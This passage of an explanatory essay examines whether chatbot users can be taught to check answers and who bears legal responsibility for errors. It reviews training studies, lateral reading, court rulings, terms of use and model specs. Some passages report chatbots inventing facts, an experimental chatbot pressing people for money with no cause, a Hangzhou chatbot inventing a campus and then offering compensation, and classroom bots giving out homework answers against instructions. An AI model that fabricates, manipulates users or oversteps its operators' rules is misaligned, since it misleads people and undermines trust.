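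Which classes attended the workshop depended on the timetable, so the groups may have differed beforehand, for example in science ability, which the researchers did not measure. Of the 162 pupils who began, 27 attended the workshop but missed the test, and another 19 did not finish all six problems. If the less motivated pupils were the most likely to miss the test, the workshop group would look better than it should. The analysis also did not account for pupils in the same class sharing a teacher and influencing one another, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

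In the study by Clerc and colleagues, pupils learned to get a fuller reply from the chatbot, which is useful when the first one is vague but does not verify the answer. The researchers neither taught pupils to check facts against outside sources nor measured whether they did.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two experiments don't show that practice works and reading doesn't, because the French workshop was also about 28 times as long as the Estonian text, and its pupils were younger and worked on different problems. A two-hour lecture might have worked as well as the workshop, or a four-minute exercise might have done as badly as the text.

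The difference in what the researchers measured is probably more important. Puppart and Aru counted the wrong answers that students accepted. Clerc and colleagues mainly counted rejected prompts and follow-up questions, but the Estonian students couldn't do either because they saw only screenshots. The workshop might have had no effect on how often students accepted ChatGPT's wrong answers to the puzzles. The text included advice on writing prompts, and might have led students to write better ones if they had been able to write any.

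The pupils improved most at the skills they had practiced, which were judging a prompt and continuing an unsatisfactory conversation. Their scores on the problems rose by only about one point out of 20. If people improve mainly at what they practice, a course meant to teach them to check answers should include practice in checking. An experiment could test this by giving one group a lecture and another an equally long exercise in checking answers, then letting both groups look things up while they judge a mix of right and wrong answers.

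### Lateral reading

The best-tested lessons in verification predate chatbots and concern websites. Most people judge an unfamiliar site by reading it closely and noticing whether it looks professional, but its owners can easily make it look that way. Professional fact-checkers instead leave the site almost at once and open new browser tabs to find out what others say about it, a practice Wineburg and McGrew (2017) named in *Lateral Reading*. In a comparison, fact-checkers did better than academics and college students, who often drew the wrong conclusion from superficial features.

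*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes three things to look for after leaving a page: whether someone has already checked the claim, where it originally came from, and who is making it. At the researchers' college, the same instructors taught some sections of a civics course with the method and others without it.

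Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, tested the method in an urban district's high schools. They trained teachers, who then gave six one-hour lessons over three months. Students who took the lessons became significantly better at judging whether online content was credible. The abstract describes a comparison with matched classes, but the Digital Inquiry Group, in a summary with the same title, calls the trial cluster-randomized, meaning that classes were assigned to the lessons at random. If the classes were only matched, other differences between them could explain part of the improvement.

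*Lateral reading* (2021), a study of an online college course, cites several more trials in which middle school, high school and college students improved after in-person lessons. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) review this research in *Althea* and report that some students still rely on weak signs of credibility after instruction, and that the benefits of information literacy lessons fade without reinforcement.

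Unlike a website, a chatbot's answer may have no author or organization to look up. In an example from an Education Week essay (2024), a chatbot wrote that an unknown British soldier fired the first shot at the Battle of Lexington and that two or three British soldiers died there. Nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldier was killed. Neither statement would sound odd to a student who did not know the history. To check them, the student would have to look up the battle itself.

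### Checking a claim about back pain

Suppose that someone with an aching lower back asks a chatbot whether traction, a treatment that stretches the spine, would help. The chatbot replies that traction takes pressure off the discs and reduces pain, and links to the website of a clinic. The person could check the answer in five steps:

1. Pick out the claim that matters. The decision depends on whether traction reduces lower back pain, and not on what it does to the discs.
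2. Open the link and find the passage that the chatbot seems to have used. William & Mary's *Lateral Reading with AI* (2026), a classroom activity, has students copy part of a Google AI summary and put it beside passages from two of its sources. The clinic's page might say only that many patients feel better after treatment, which is weaker than the chatbot's claim.
3. Leave the clinic's website and search for the clinic's name. If it sells traction, it may still be right, but it has a reason to exaggerate.
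4. Search for the claim and open a page that the chatbot did not cite, preferably from an organization with nothing to sell. Cochrane, which reviews the results of medical trials, has assessed traction for low back pain and found it unhelpful.
5. Compare the sources. A review of the trials is much better evidence than a clinic's description of its own patients, so the chatbot's answer is probably wrong. Someone with other symptoms would still need to see whether the review applies to them, or ask a doctor.

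In the train ticket example, the answer had a 4% chance of being wrong, and a check caught 70% of errors and took £1.25 of the user's time. With the same figures, checking before paying £200 for a course of traction saves an expected £5.60, so it is worth the effort even without counting the weeks of untreated pain.

The same steps can also confirm a right answer. If the chatbot said that melatonin helps with jet lag, the search would lead to another Cochrane review, which found that it does. Someone who had learned only to distrust chatbots would reject both answers.

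The third and fourth steps matter because a careless search can strengthen a false belief. Churina and colleagues cite research in which people who searched online to evaluate false stories became more likely to believe them. A person who typed the chatbot's sentence into a search engine might find three more clinics that sell traction and mistake them for independent confirmation.

### A chatbot that coaches people to check

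Some teachers already apply lateral reading to AI. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* provides a one-hour lesson for history and social science classes. In *Traditional Information Literacy Instruction Prepares Students to Evaluate AI Texts*, Laflen (2026) argues that students can evaluate AI texts with the methods they already learn for other sources. Stanford Impact Labs describes a team that made 15- and 45-second videos on lateral reading and similar skills and plans to develop and test lessons on AI. Most evidence that such lessons work still comes from tests with websites.

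Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, tested whether a chatbot could coach people in lateral reading while they searched. They randomly divided 261 people into three groups and gave each person one health question, about traction, melatonin or antioxidants for female infertility. The first group saw ordinary search results. The second also saw an AI summary generated with instructions to give the wrong answer. The third saw both, plus a chatbot that suggested ways to check information but would not answer the question.

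Many people talked to the coach at length and reflected on their own reasoning, but they did not get significantly more answers right or explore the search results more. Bink and colleagues attribute this partly to time, since people chatting with the coach were not reading other pages. Participants also tended to favor positive information about treatments, and some wanted a quick answer instead of questions.

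The experiment does not show that lateral reading fails with AI answers. The researchers expected the whole session to last seven minutes, whereas the high school students had six hours of lessons. The coach also could not see what people had searched for or opened, so it could not tell people when they were reading a page from a company that sells the treatment.

### Judging news after a month with a chatbot

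Using a chatbot to check information might teach people to check, if they pick up its methods. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, studied this at the MIT Media Lab with 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items, each a picture with a headline, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

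| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same items, after talking to the chatbot instead of before | +21.3 points |
| New items at the end of a session, week 4 instead of week 0 | −15.3 points |
| Items at the start of a session, week 4 instead of week 0 | −6.8 points (not significant) |

The chatbot clearly helped people while they had it, but there is no sign that they learned to do without it. Whether it made them worse is less certain. The 15-point fall in unaided accuracy reported in MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* is measured from the end of the first session, when participants had already used the chatbot, and not from before the study, as the article says. Accuracy at the start of each session, before participants used the chatbot that day, is a fairer test of lasting skill, and it fell by an amount small enough to be due to chance.

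Nearly all of the fall came from people taking fake items to be real. Rani and colleagues suggest that people may have been tired at the end of a session, or may have briefly come to depend on the chatbot and then recovered. The study had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot, so boredom or harder items in the last session could also explain the fall.

Some trust in the chatbot was also warranted, because before the study began the researchers had removed the six news items it got wrong. Participants who deferred to it therefore got reliable answers, but they missed a chance to practice, which would matter when they had to judge something without it.

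### Asking questions instead of giving verdicts

The MIT researchers propose that chatbots ask more questions and give fewer answers. For example, a chatbot might ask where the light in a photograph is coming from and let the user notice that the shadows point in different directions, rather than explain this and call the photograph fake. Danry told MIT News that the choice is "very much a trade-off between speed and effort."

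The study did not test this proposal directly, because every participant used the same chatbot, which was instructed to persuade. The researchers had a language model label 21 kinds of conversational move, and calculated how each correlated with accuracy on fake items. Guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation and higher accuracy on new items afterwards. The second correlation was modest (0.29) and barely significant (*p* = 0.047). With 21 moves tested, one or more may well reach significance by chance.

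Guiding questions correlated even more strongly with people's accuracy before they spoke to the chatbot (0.46). Rani and colleagues take this as a sign of learning over the four weeks. It could also mean that the chatbot asked more questions of people who were already good at spotting fakes. Only an experiment that randomly assigns people to a chatbot that asks questions or one that gives verdicts could separate these explanations.

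Churina and colleagues came closer to such an experiment. They randomly assigned 640 American adults to three groups. One group explored evidence about a disputed claim with an AI system called Althea, which invited them to form their own judgment. Another received Althea's verdict with its sources, and the third read unrelated news. The researchers later recruited 321 more people to evaluate a claim in their usual way, with any websites or tools they liked. After ten days, the participants who returned judged new claims without Althea.

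| Group | Accuracy right after the task | Accuracy on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Guided exploration | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Verdict with sources | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

The guided group did no better on new claims than people who had read unrelated news, which counts against the idea that guidance alone builds a lasting skill. But the paper is inconsistent about whether this group also eventually saw a verdict, so the experiment may not have tested the effect of an AI system withholding one.

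The strong result for people who searched by themselves fits other research in which people remember more of what they worked out than of what they were told. But the benefit is surprisingly large for one short session without feedback. Only 46% of this group returned after ten days, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups, and those who returned may have been more able or conscientious. Churina and colleagues report that the advantage remains after a pessimistic correction for dropouts, but they recruited this group separately, so it could have differed from the others in ways that such a correction would miss.

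People least liked the unaided session, in which they searched for themselves and then judged new claims. They rated it 3.5 out of 5, compared with at least 4.4 for every other batch of sessions.

### Overconfidence among people who know about AI

Training can also backfire if it makes people too sure that they can spot AI's mistakes. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school entrance exam. They scored about three points higher than people who had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately.

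The finding is a correlation, so it does not show that learning about AI makes people overconfident. Participants rated their own AI literacy, and someone who overrates their knowledge of AI may overrate their test score for the same reason. Similarly, *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* cites evidence that Swedish students who think they are good at judging digital sources have particular difficulty doing so.

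Other evidence, however, suggests that knowledge of AI reduces overreliance. Puppart and Aru cite a study in which people who knew more about AI were less prone to both overreliance and underreliance. In another study, clinicians with no familiarity with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment that an AI system recommended as those who were extremely familiar with it. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who knew terms such as "hallucination" did better when the chatbot was wrong. Knowledge may help people judge an answer without helping them assess how well they have judged it.

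People's opinions of their own skill are a poor measure of whether training has worked. Among the French pupils, scores on a questionnaire about generative AI had almost no correlation (0.01) with scores on the science problems. Over the four weeks of the MIT study, 18 of the 67 participants came to feel that the chatbot was teaching them to spot fakes, but the group as a whole did not improve. If a school asked its students whether an AI course had helped, they could easily say yes even if they checked answers no better than before.

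### Playing the part of a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, measured what people did after a tutorial as well as what they said about it. In the tutorial, LLMimic, people play a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate model answers and choose the reply a human rater would prefer, while a score shows how well they are learning. The examples include biased and manipulative text.

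The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to LLMimic or a video on the history of AI. Participants then talked with a chatbot that asked them to donate to a children's charity, asked them for money without any good cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel. The odds that someone went along with the chatbot were 42% lower after LLMimic than after the video, though the data are compatible with a reduction between 1% and 66%.

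Someone may refuse to give a chatbot money and still believe what it says about medicines, so resisting persuasion is different from checking facts. Refusing also wasn't always the better choice, because one of the requests was for a genuine charity, and the share of people persuaded fell there too. Among those who paid, the LLMimic group gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause, which could mean that they distinguished better between the two requests. But this comparison leaves out everyone who refused, so the difference may have arisen only because the tutorial changed who paid.

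Average trust in AI fell by about the same amount after the LLMimic tutorial as after the video. So if the tutorial worked, it probably wasn't because it made people trust AI less in general. Participants talked to the persuasive chatbot soon after the tutorial, so the experiment didn't test whether any effect would last until the next day.

### What teachers did after a course

Schools will need teachers who can check AI systems themselves. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed 87 college educators who took an online course on AI. The full course was meant to take about four hours a week for nine weeks, and covered the limitations of AI, how to write prompts and how to evaluate replies. As an assignment, participants built 214 chatbots for their own work. The researchers analyzed the instructions the educators wrote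 for these chatbots and more than 17,000 messages from a year and a half of use.

Educators clearly put some of the training into practice. Colleagues tried 63 of the chatbots, and students or other users adopted 36, although the course did not require educators to release them. Educators had tested 91% of the ordinary uses that later came up.

The educators were much less thorough in looking for problems. Only 14% of the chatbots went through repeated rounds of testing and revision, and fewer than 10% of the educators' instructions mentioned that a chatbot might invent facts. Users tried to misuse the chatbots in 23 ways, counting each kind of misuse separately for each chatbot, and the educators had tested for only six. For example, students asked for finished answers to their homework, and some chatbots supplied them. In 92% of these failures, the educator had told the chatbot not to give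 direct answers but had usually not checked whether this instruction worked.

How much support people had while practicing seems to have mattered. The course gave educators a template with spaces for the chatbot's role, its audience and the steps it should follow, and each of these appeared in nearly nine in ten sets of instructions. The course also taught them to include worked examples, but the template had no space for these, and only 31% did so. A template for checking might help in a similar way, perhaps with spaces for the claim, the source and a page that the chatbot did not cite.

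Xiao and colleagues did not test the educators before the course, so they cannot say how much of this behavior the training caused. Educators who signed up for a course on AI were probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Those who tested more did not have fewer failures after release, perhaps because they kept trying the questions a cooperative student would ask. Someone who checks a chatbot by asking it things they already know may likewise learn little about how it handles questions they cannot answer.

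## Who is held responsible for checking

Teaching people to check chatbot answers assumes that checking is their job. Chatbot companies assume the same in their terms of use, but judges and regulators have not always agreed.

### What users agree to do

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on January 1, 2026, for individual users outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, where a separate version applies. Users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness" before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. They also agree not to treat ChatGPT as their only source of factual information or as a substitute for professional advice. They may not use output about a person to make medical, legal or other important decisions about that person. Read literally, this last rule would bar a parent from acting on a reply about their child's medicine, though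 OpenAI probably had employers, lenders and insurers in mind.

Anthropic demands more checking in its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), under which users should not rely on any answer from Claude without independently confirming that it is accurate. It warns that a wrong answer may look right because it is detailed, and forbids users to rely on Claude when buying or selling securities.

Google mainly rules out certain uses. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) tells users not to rely on Gemini for diagnosis, treatment, or legal, financial or other professional help. A help page, *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, asks users to double-check Gemini's statements about people.

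OpenAI and Anthropic both make users accept the risk of acting on an answer. Each company limits its total liability, as far as the law allows, to $100 or the user's recent payments, whichever is greater. OpenAI counts payments over 12 months and Anthropic over six. A free user who was seriously harmed could therefore recover at most $100 under these terms.

Hardly anyone could follow Anthropic's rule exactly. Checking ten answers a day for five minutes each would take 50 minutes, and by the cost-benefit rule most of that time would be wasted. The line on ChatGPT's screen is more realistic because it suggests checking only important information. Claude's screen has carried a similar reminder to double-check its responses. The terms exist mainly to settle who bears a loss and give users little help deciding which answers to check.

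Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, compared the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat as of November 2025. None of the six companies gave any assurance of accuracy. All of them made users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs broke no rules, for example on copyright or harmful content, but none explained how users could do this. This duty is separate from checking facts, but both are difficult for the same reason, because the company controls the model and its hidden instructions while the user can only reword the question. Pandit and colleagues argue that such terms are probably unfair under EU consumer law, though this is their interpretation, not a court ruling.

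Companies also promote their chatbots for serious work but disclaim such use in the small print. Microsoft's terms of October 2025 described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" while the company was selling Copilot to businesses. TechBriefly's *Microsoft faces backlash over Copilot warning in its own terms* (2026) reports that Microsoft called this "legacy language" and promised to change it.

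### A refund and a false accusation

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay for its chatbot's mistake. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets at the normal price and applied for the reduction. He did not get it, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

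To win, Moffatt had to show negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt, and that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, replied that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada had not explained why customers should double-check one part of its site against another or how they could know which part to believe. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

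Rivers did not decide whether a contract could have shifted the risk to the customer. Air Canada tried to rely on its terms but never submitted the relevant section. It also gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been a language model.

By contrast, a US court dismissed Walters v. OpenAI. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* recounts how Frederick Riehl, who edits a website for gun owners, asked ChatGPT in May 2023 to summarize a lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely replied that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of financial misconduct. Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, sued OpenAI for defamation.

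On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI. In passages quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, she reasoned that Riehl had seen repeated disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things, and that a reasonable user in his position would not have taken the answer as fact without trying to verify it. Riehl established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. According to AEI, an American think tank, ChatGPT had also warned him that it could not open the link to the complaint and had no information about the period when it was filed.

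Tedone (2026) points out in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the warnings were only one of three independent grounds for the ruling. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault or that he was entitled to recover damages, so he would have lost even if Riehl had seen no disclaimer.

| | Moffatt v. Air Canada | Walters v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
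| Who sued | The person who asked the question | A person named in the answer |
| Whether the user believed the answer | Yes, and bought tickets | No, and soon found the error |
| Warnings in the ruling | None | General disclaimers and specific notices |
| Subject of the answer | The company's own fares | Someone else's lawsuit |
| Loss | C$650.88 | None |

These facts explain most of the difference. An airline is the best source on its own fares, so Moffatt had little reason to look for a better one. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the document, so it was a poor source on the document's contents.

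Neither ruling settles what would happen if a parent saw a general disclaimer, still believed a chatbot's wrong dose and harmed a child. The company could cite Walters and argue that believing the answer was unreasonable. The parent's lawyer could reply that Riehl had received specific warnings, had seen invented answers before and never acted on the accusation. Tedone also expects disclaimers to become a weaker defense as chatbots improve and people come to trust them. It is hard to argue that no reasonable person would take a chatbot's answers as fact if they are right 97% of the time.

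### Rulings in Germany and China

A Munich court gave much less weight to users' ability to check. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the court's decision of May 28, 2026, which held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries above search results. An overview had described a publisher as running subscription scams under shifting names. The judgment (LG München I, 2026) also bars Google from repeating the claim that the publisher demanded money from customers who had already paid.

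Google argued that users generally know AI can be wrong and that they should verify its answers. Users could do this from the screen, since parts of the AI Overview had icons that opened the relevant search results, according to the text published by Gesetze Bayern (2026), the Bavarian state's legal database. The court was not persuaded, and Kumari's *Who's liable when AI gets it wrong?* reports the court's observation that AI Overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every answer before trusting it. The ruling, as quoted in Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026), describes the overview as "a self-contained statement with independently understandable content".

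PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* lists the court's reasons for treating the overview differently from ordinary search results. Google's system generated new wording, the overview contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and the publishers would otherwise have had no legal remedy. The last reason is particularly strong when an answer harms someone other than the user. The publishers could not make searchers open the sources, and a customer who believed the overview would have bought elsewhere.

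The court issued a preliminary injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. In German law, unlike in Walters, such an injunction does not require proof of fault or financial loss. Google said it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). A Hamburg court had already held the operator of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, liable for a false public statement about an association's funding (OECD, *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, 2026). In July 2026, German media regulators decided that AI search engines and chatbots count as content providers, and Google planned to appeal that decision too (CNA, *German media regulator says Google's AI Overviews subject to German media law*).

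The German court cases concern people and organizations named in false answers. A case in Hangzhou, China, arose from a user's own private chat. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, reports that in June 2025 a man named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and the chatbot invented a campus. When Liang showed it evidence that the campus did not exist, the chatbot offered to compensate him if it was wrong and suggested that he sue, which he did, for nearly 10,000 yuan.

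The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed Liang's claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed. The court held that the chatbot could not make a promise on the company's behalf. According to CADE's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors*, the court treated the answer as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove that the developer was at fault and that he had suffered concrete harm. He had shown no such harm.

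In a pending American case involving far more serious harm, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice and led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The court may have to decide whether he was entitled to believe ChatGPT about his own health.

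### What EU law requires

The AI literacy duty in the EU's AI Act does little for people who use chatbots at home. As adopted in 2024, Article 4 requires companies that provide AI systems, and organizations that use them ("deployers"), to take measures so that their staff and others who operate the systems on their behalf know enough about AI. The Act does not count people using AI for personal purposes as deployers, so they have neither the duty nor a right to training. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the duty on companies with one on itself and national governments to encourage such training. Neither version would require a company such as OpenAI to teach people at home how to check a chatbot's answers.

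Liability rules could matter more. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. A company cannot use its terms of use to exclude this liability or cap it at $100.

It is less clear whether a wrong answer counts as a defect, because the directive's preamble excludes information itself from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the earlier directive, the EU's highest court ruled that inaccurate advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had recommended applying grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction. A chatbot company could argue that its chatbot's answers are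 also just information. A claimant could respond that the newspaper only printed a columnist's advice, whereas a chatbot is software made to produce answers and is defective if it produces dangerous ones.

Even a successful argument would help only some users, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. It could apply to the child's medicine, but not to the traveller's £50 ticket or the saver's pension.

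### When an institution lends its name

Many people encounter chatbots on the websites of banks, airlines and hospitals. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research relevant to such chatbots. They separate skepticism (recognizing that an answer may need checking) from verification and reliance. All 18 studies they compared examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two skepticism.

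Few of these studies took place in real organizations. People might check a chatbot less when it carries a familiar logo, since they could reasonably assume, for example, that a hospital had reviewed what its chatbot tells patients. Blanchard and colleagues consider this plausible but understudied. They also note that promoting a chatbot as reliable can cancel out the disclaimer beside it. In *Google liable for hallucinations*, the critic Gary Marcus similarly complains that AI companies advertise superhuman intelligence, then tell users that checking is up to them. American regulators have acted against some exaggerated claims. DoNotPay, for example, paid $193,000 after claiming without evidence that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer.

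Contracts pass the work of checking from one party to the next. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make the business customer solely responsible for evaluating the accuracy of outputs. A reseller's copy of Anthropic's customer terms requires the customer to evaluate outputs and also to notify its own users that they should not rely on factual claims without checking them. A clinic could therefore buy a chatbot from a company that does not guarantee its answers, and offer it to patients with a notice that the clinic does not guarantee them either.

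In Moffatt, the tribunal held the organization responsible for checking. Blanchard and colleagues see the same pattern when courts penalize lawyers for filing invented citations. In their reading, the professional or organization that uses AI remains responsible for verifying what it presents to others. One practical reason is that an airline knows its refund rules and can test its chatbot against them, while a customer usually has one question and cannot see how the chatbot answered anyone else. The airline also gains from needing fewer employees to answer questions.

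Organizations could also give better warnings than a general chatbot can. Blanchard and colleagues found weak and mixed evidence for general warnings. But they describe research in which telling people where an AI system tended to fail helped them detect errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. An airline that knew its chatbot confused refund deadlines could show a warning only beside answers about deadlines, though correcting the chatbot would be better.

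### What companies ask of their models

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution asks Claude to express calibrated uncertainty, acknowledge when it does not know something, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. But it accepts reliance that people would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. Anthropic also recognizes that people reasonably trust a good doctor or encyclopedia without checking, as long as the source is reliable and their trust depends on that reliability. This is close to Hardwig's argument for deferring to experts.

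The constitution also discourages unnecessary caveats and treats an unhelpful answer as having a downside of its own. So Anthropic tells users in a contract not to rely on anything they have not confirmed, while training Claude to give frank and useful answers that many of them will rely on. The two documents have different purposes and do not strictly contradict each other. But users read many more of Claude's answers than of Anthropic's contracts, and will probably judge from the answers how much to rely on Claude.

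OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The 2025 versions rank outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under them, the model should mention uncertainty, especially where it could affect what the user does. On medical, legal and financial questions, the model should give useful information, state its limitations briefly and recommend a professional when appropriate.

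Under this ranking, hedging improves a wrong answer but worsens a right one, so a model can follow it well only if it can identify, at least roughly, which of its answers are wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues found that current models express uncertainty poorly, so these rules are better evidence of the companies' aims than of the answers users receive.

### Models that decline or express doubt

If companies could identify doubtful answers, users would have less checking to do. Blanchard and colleagues cite a method for doing this without an outside source, called semantic entropy. Software puts the same question to the model several times and groups the replies by meaning. If the replies differ in meaning, the answer is probably a guess. Blanchard and colleagues also cite experiments in which people were better at judging answers when the model's wording matched its actual confidence.

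Generating ten replies instead of one costs the company roughly ten times as much for that question, and the user may wait longer. The method also misses errors that the model makes every time. If the model has learned the wrong interval between doses, ten consistent replies will make the wrong answer look reliable.

Declining to answer also has a downside for the user. Suppose that, compared with no answer, a right answer brings a benefit *G* and a wrong one does harm *H*. A model that is right with probability *q* should answer only if *qG* is greater than (1 − *q*)*H*, that is, if *q* exceeds *H*/(*G* + *H*). If a wrong drug dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should decline whenever its probability of being right is below 90%. For a museum's opening hours, where the harm and benefit may be about equal, the threshold is about 50%.

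If the flagging software in the earlier example withheld doubtful answers instead of marking them, users would avoid 1.8 wrong answers in every 100 but lose 4.85 right ones, because the software also flags some right answers. Withholding is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 2.7 times as much harm as a right one does good. Some people who got no answer would also guess or turn to a worse source.

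### Answers from reviewed guidance

A chatbot can search approved documents and base its answer on what it finds, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Blanchard and colleagues say this method can ground answers in verified knowledge when properly designed. But in Moffatt, the chatbot contradicted the correct policy even though that policy was one click away. A safer design would quote the relevant passage word for word, with its date and a link, and keep any chatbot explanation visibly separate.

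Whoever writes the guidance bears much of the cost. NICE's guidelines are publicly funded, and a chatbot company can use them without repeating the work. The company would still have to keep its collection current and test whether its software chose the right passage. The main limitation is that no collection of guidelines covers every combination of illness, age and medicine that people ask about.

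### Referral to a professional

Referring people to a doctor or lawyer costs the chatbot company almost nothing, because the professional does the work and the patient, an insurer or the taxpayer pays for it. OpenAI says 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. If ChatGPT sent 1% of them to a professional they would not otherwise have seen, there would be three million extra consultations a week. The surge in calls to French poison centres shows the strain that even unplanned referrals can cause.

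Referral works best when it is selective. A chatbot that asked about the danger signs in NICE's fever guidance, and told the parent to take the child to hospital if any were present, could help a great deal. If it recommended a doctor after every question about a mild fever, parents would learn to ignore the advice. Referral also does little for people who turned to the chatbot because they could not reach or afford a professional.

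### Expert audits of sampled answers

Experts could not review every answer before the user reads it. If each of those 300 million people asked one health question a week, and each answer took five minutes to review, the work would take 25 million hours a week and require more than 600,000 full-time reviewers. Reviewing a random sample is much cheaper. If the error rate were 3%, a sample of 1,000 answers would be enough to estimate it to within about one percentage point. Reviewing that sample, at five minutes an answer and £100 an hour, would cost about £8,300.

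Finding rare errors requires larger samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers, experts would have to read about 30,000 answers, at a cost of £250,000. A large company could easily afford this, and could reduce the cost by sampling more heavily from high-risk subjects such as medicine doses. An audit usually comes too late for the people whose answers were sampled, but it can lead to corrections for later users. Publishing the results by subject would also help people judge which answers to check.

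Google already has human reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats, according to its privacy notice. They assess whether the responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google does not describe them there as doctors or lawyers, or say how often they find errors. OpenAI also uses human review, though the purpose it gives in its *Europe Terms of Use* is content moderation.

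Users give up some privacy for these reviews. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but a description of a rare illness in a small town could still identify someone. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their own copy. Users can stop Google from using future chats for improvement by turning off the Keep Activity setting, though human reviewers may still read some chats for safety and security.

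Google also advises people not to enter anything confidential that they would not want a reviewer to see. But the parent may have to mention the child's weight, illnesses and other medicines to get a useful answer. Auditors could instead use chats from volunteers or questions written by doctors. Both would protect privacy better, but volunteers may ask different questions from everyone else, and doctors are unlikely to leave out a vital symptom the way real patients do.

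### The case for leaving it to users

Users can decide how much checking a question deserves because they know things that a company does not. A traveller knows whether buying another £50 ticket would be a nuisance or a disaster, and a parent can see how ill a child looks. Adults also have a right to read uncertain information and take their own risks, as they do with library books and advice from friends. A company that withheld every answer someone might misuse would be making those decisions for them.

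Making companies pay for every error could also reduce access to chatbot answers. Cason reasoned in Walters that if knowing a model can make mistakes were enough to prove negligence, nobody could operate ChatGPT, however careful they were. The Hangzhou court warned that liability without fault could hinder innovation, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*. A company facing such liability could protect itself by no longer answering questions about medicine and law. Users would then lose a source that is usually right, which would mainly harm people who have no family doctor or solicitor to ask instead.

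These arguments support leaving decisions to users more strongly than they support relying on users to find the errors. The user knows the stakes, but the company can measure how often its chatbot is wrong and can correct a mistake for everyone at once. If a million people asked the same question about train tickets, and each spent £1.25 worth of time checking the answer, they would spend £1.25 million worth of time in total. Testing and correcting that one answer would cost the company far less. The company has less reason to do this if users bear nearly all the losses.

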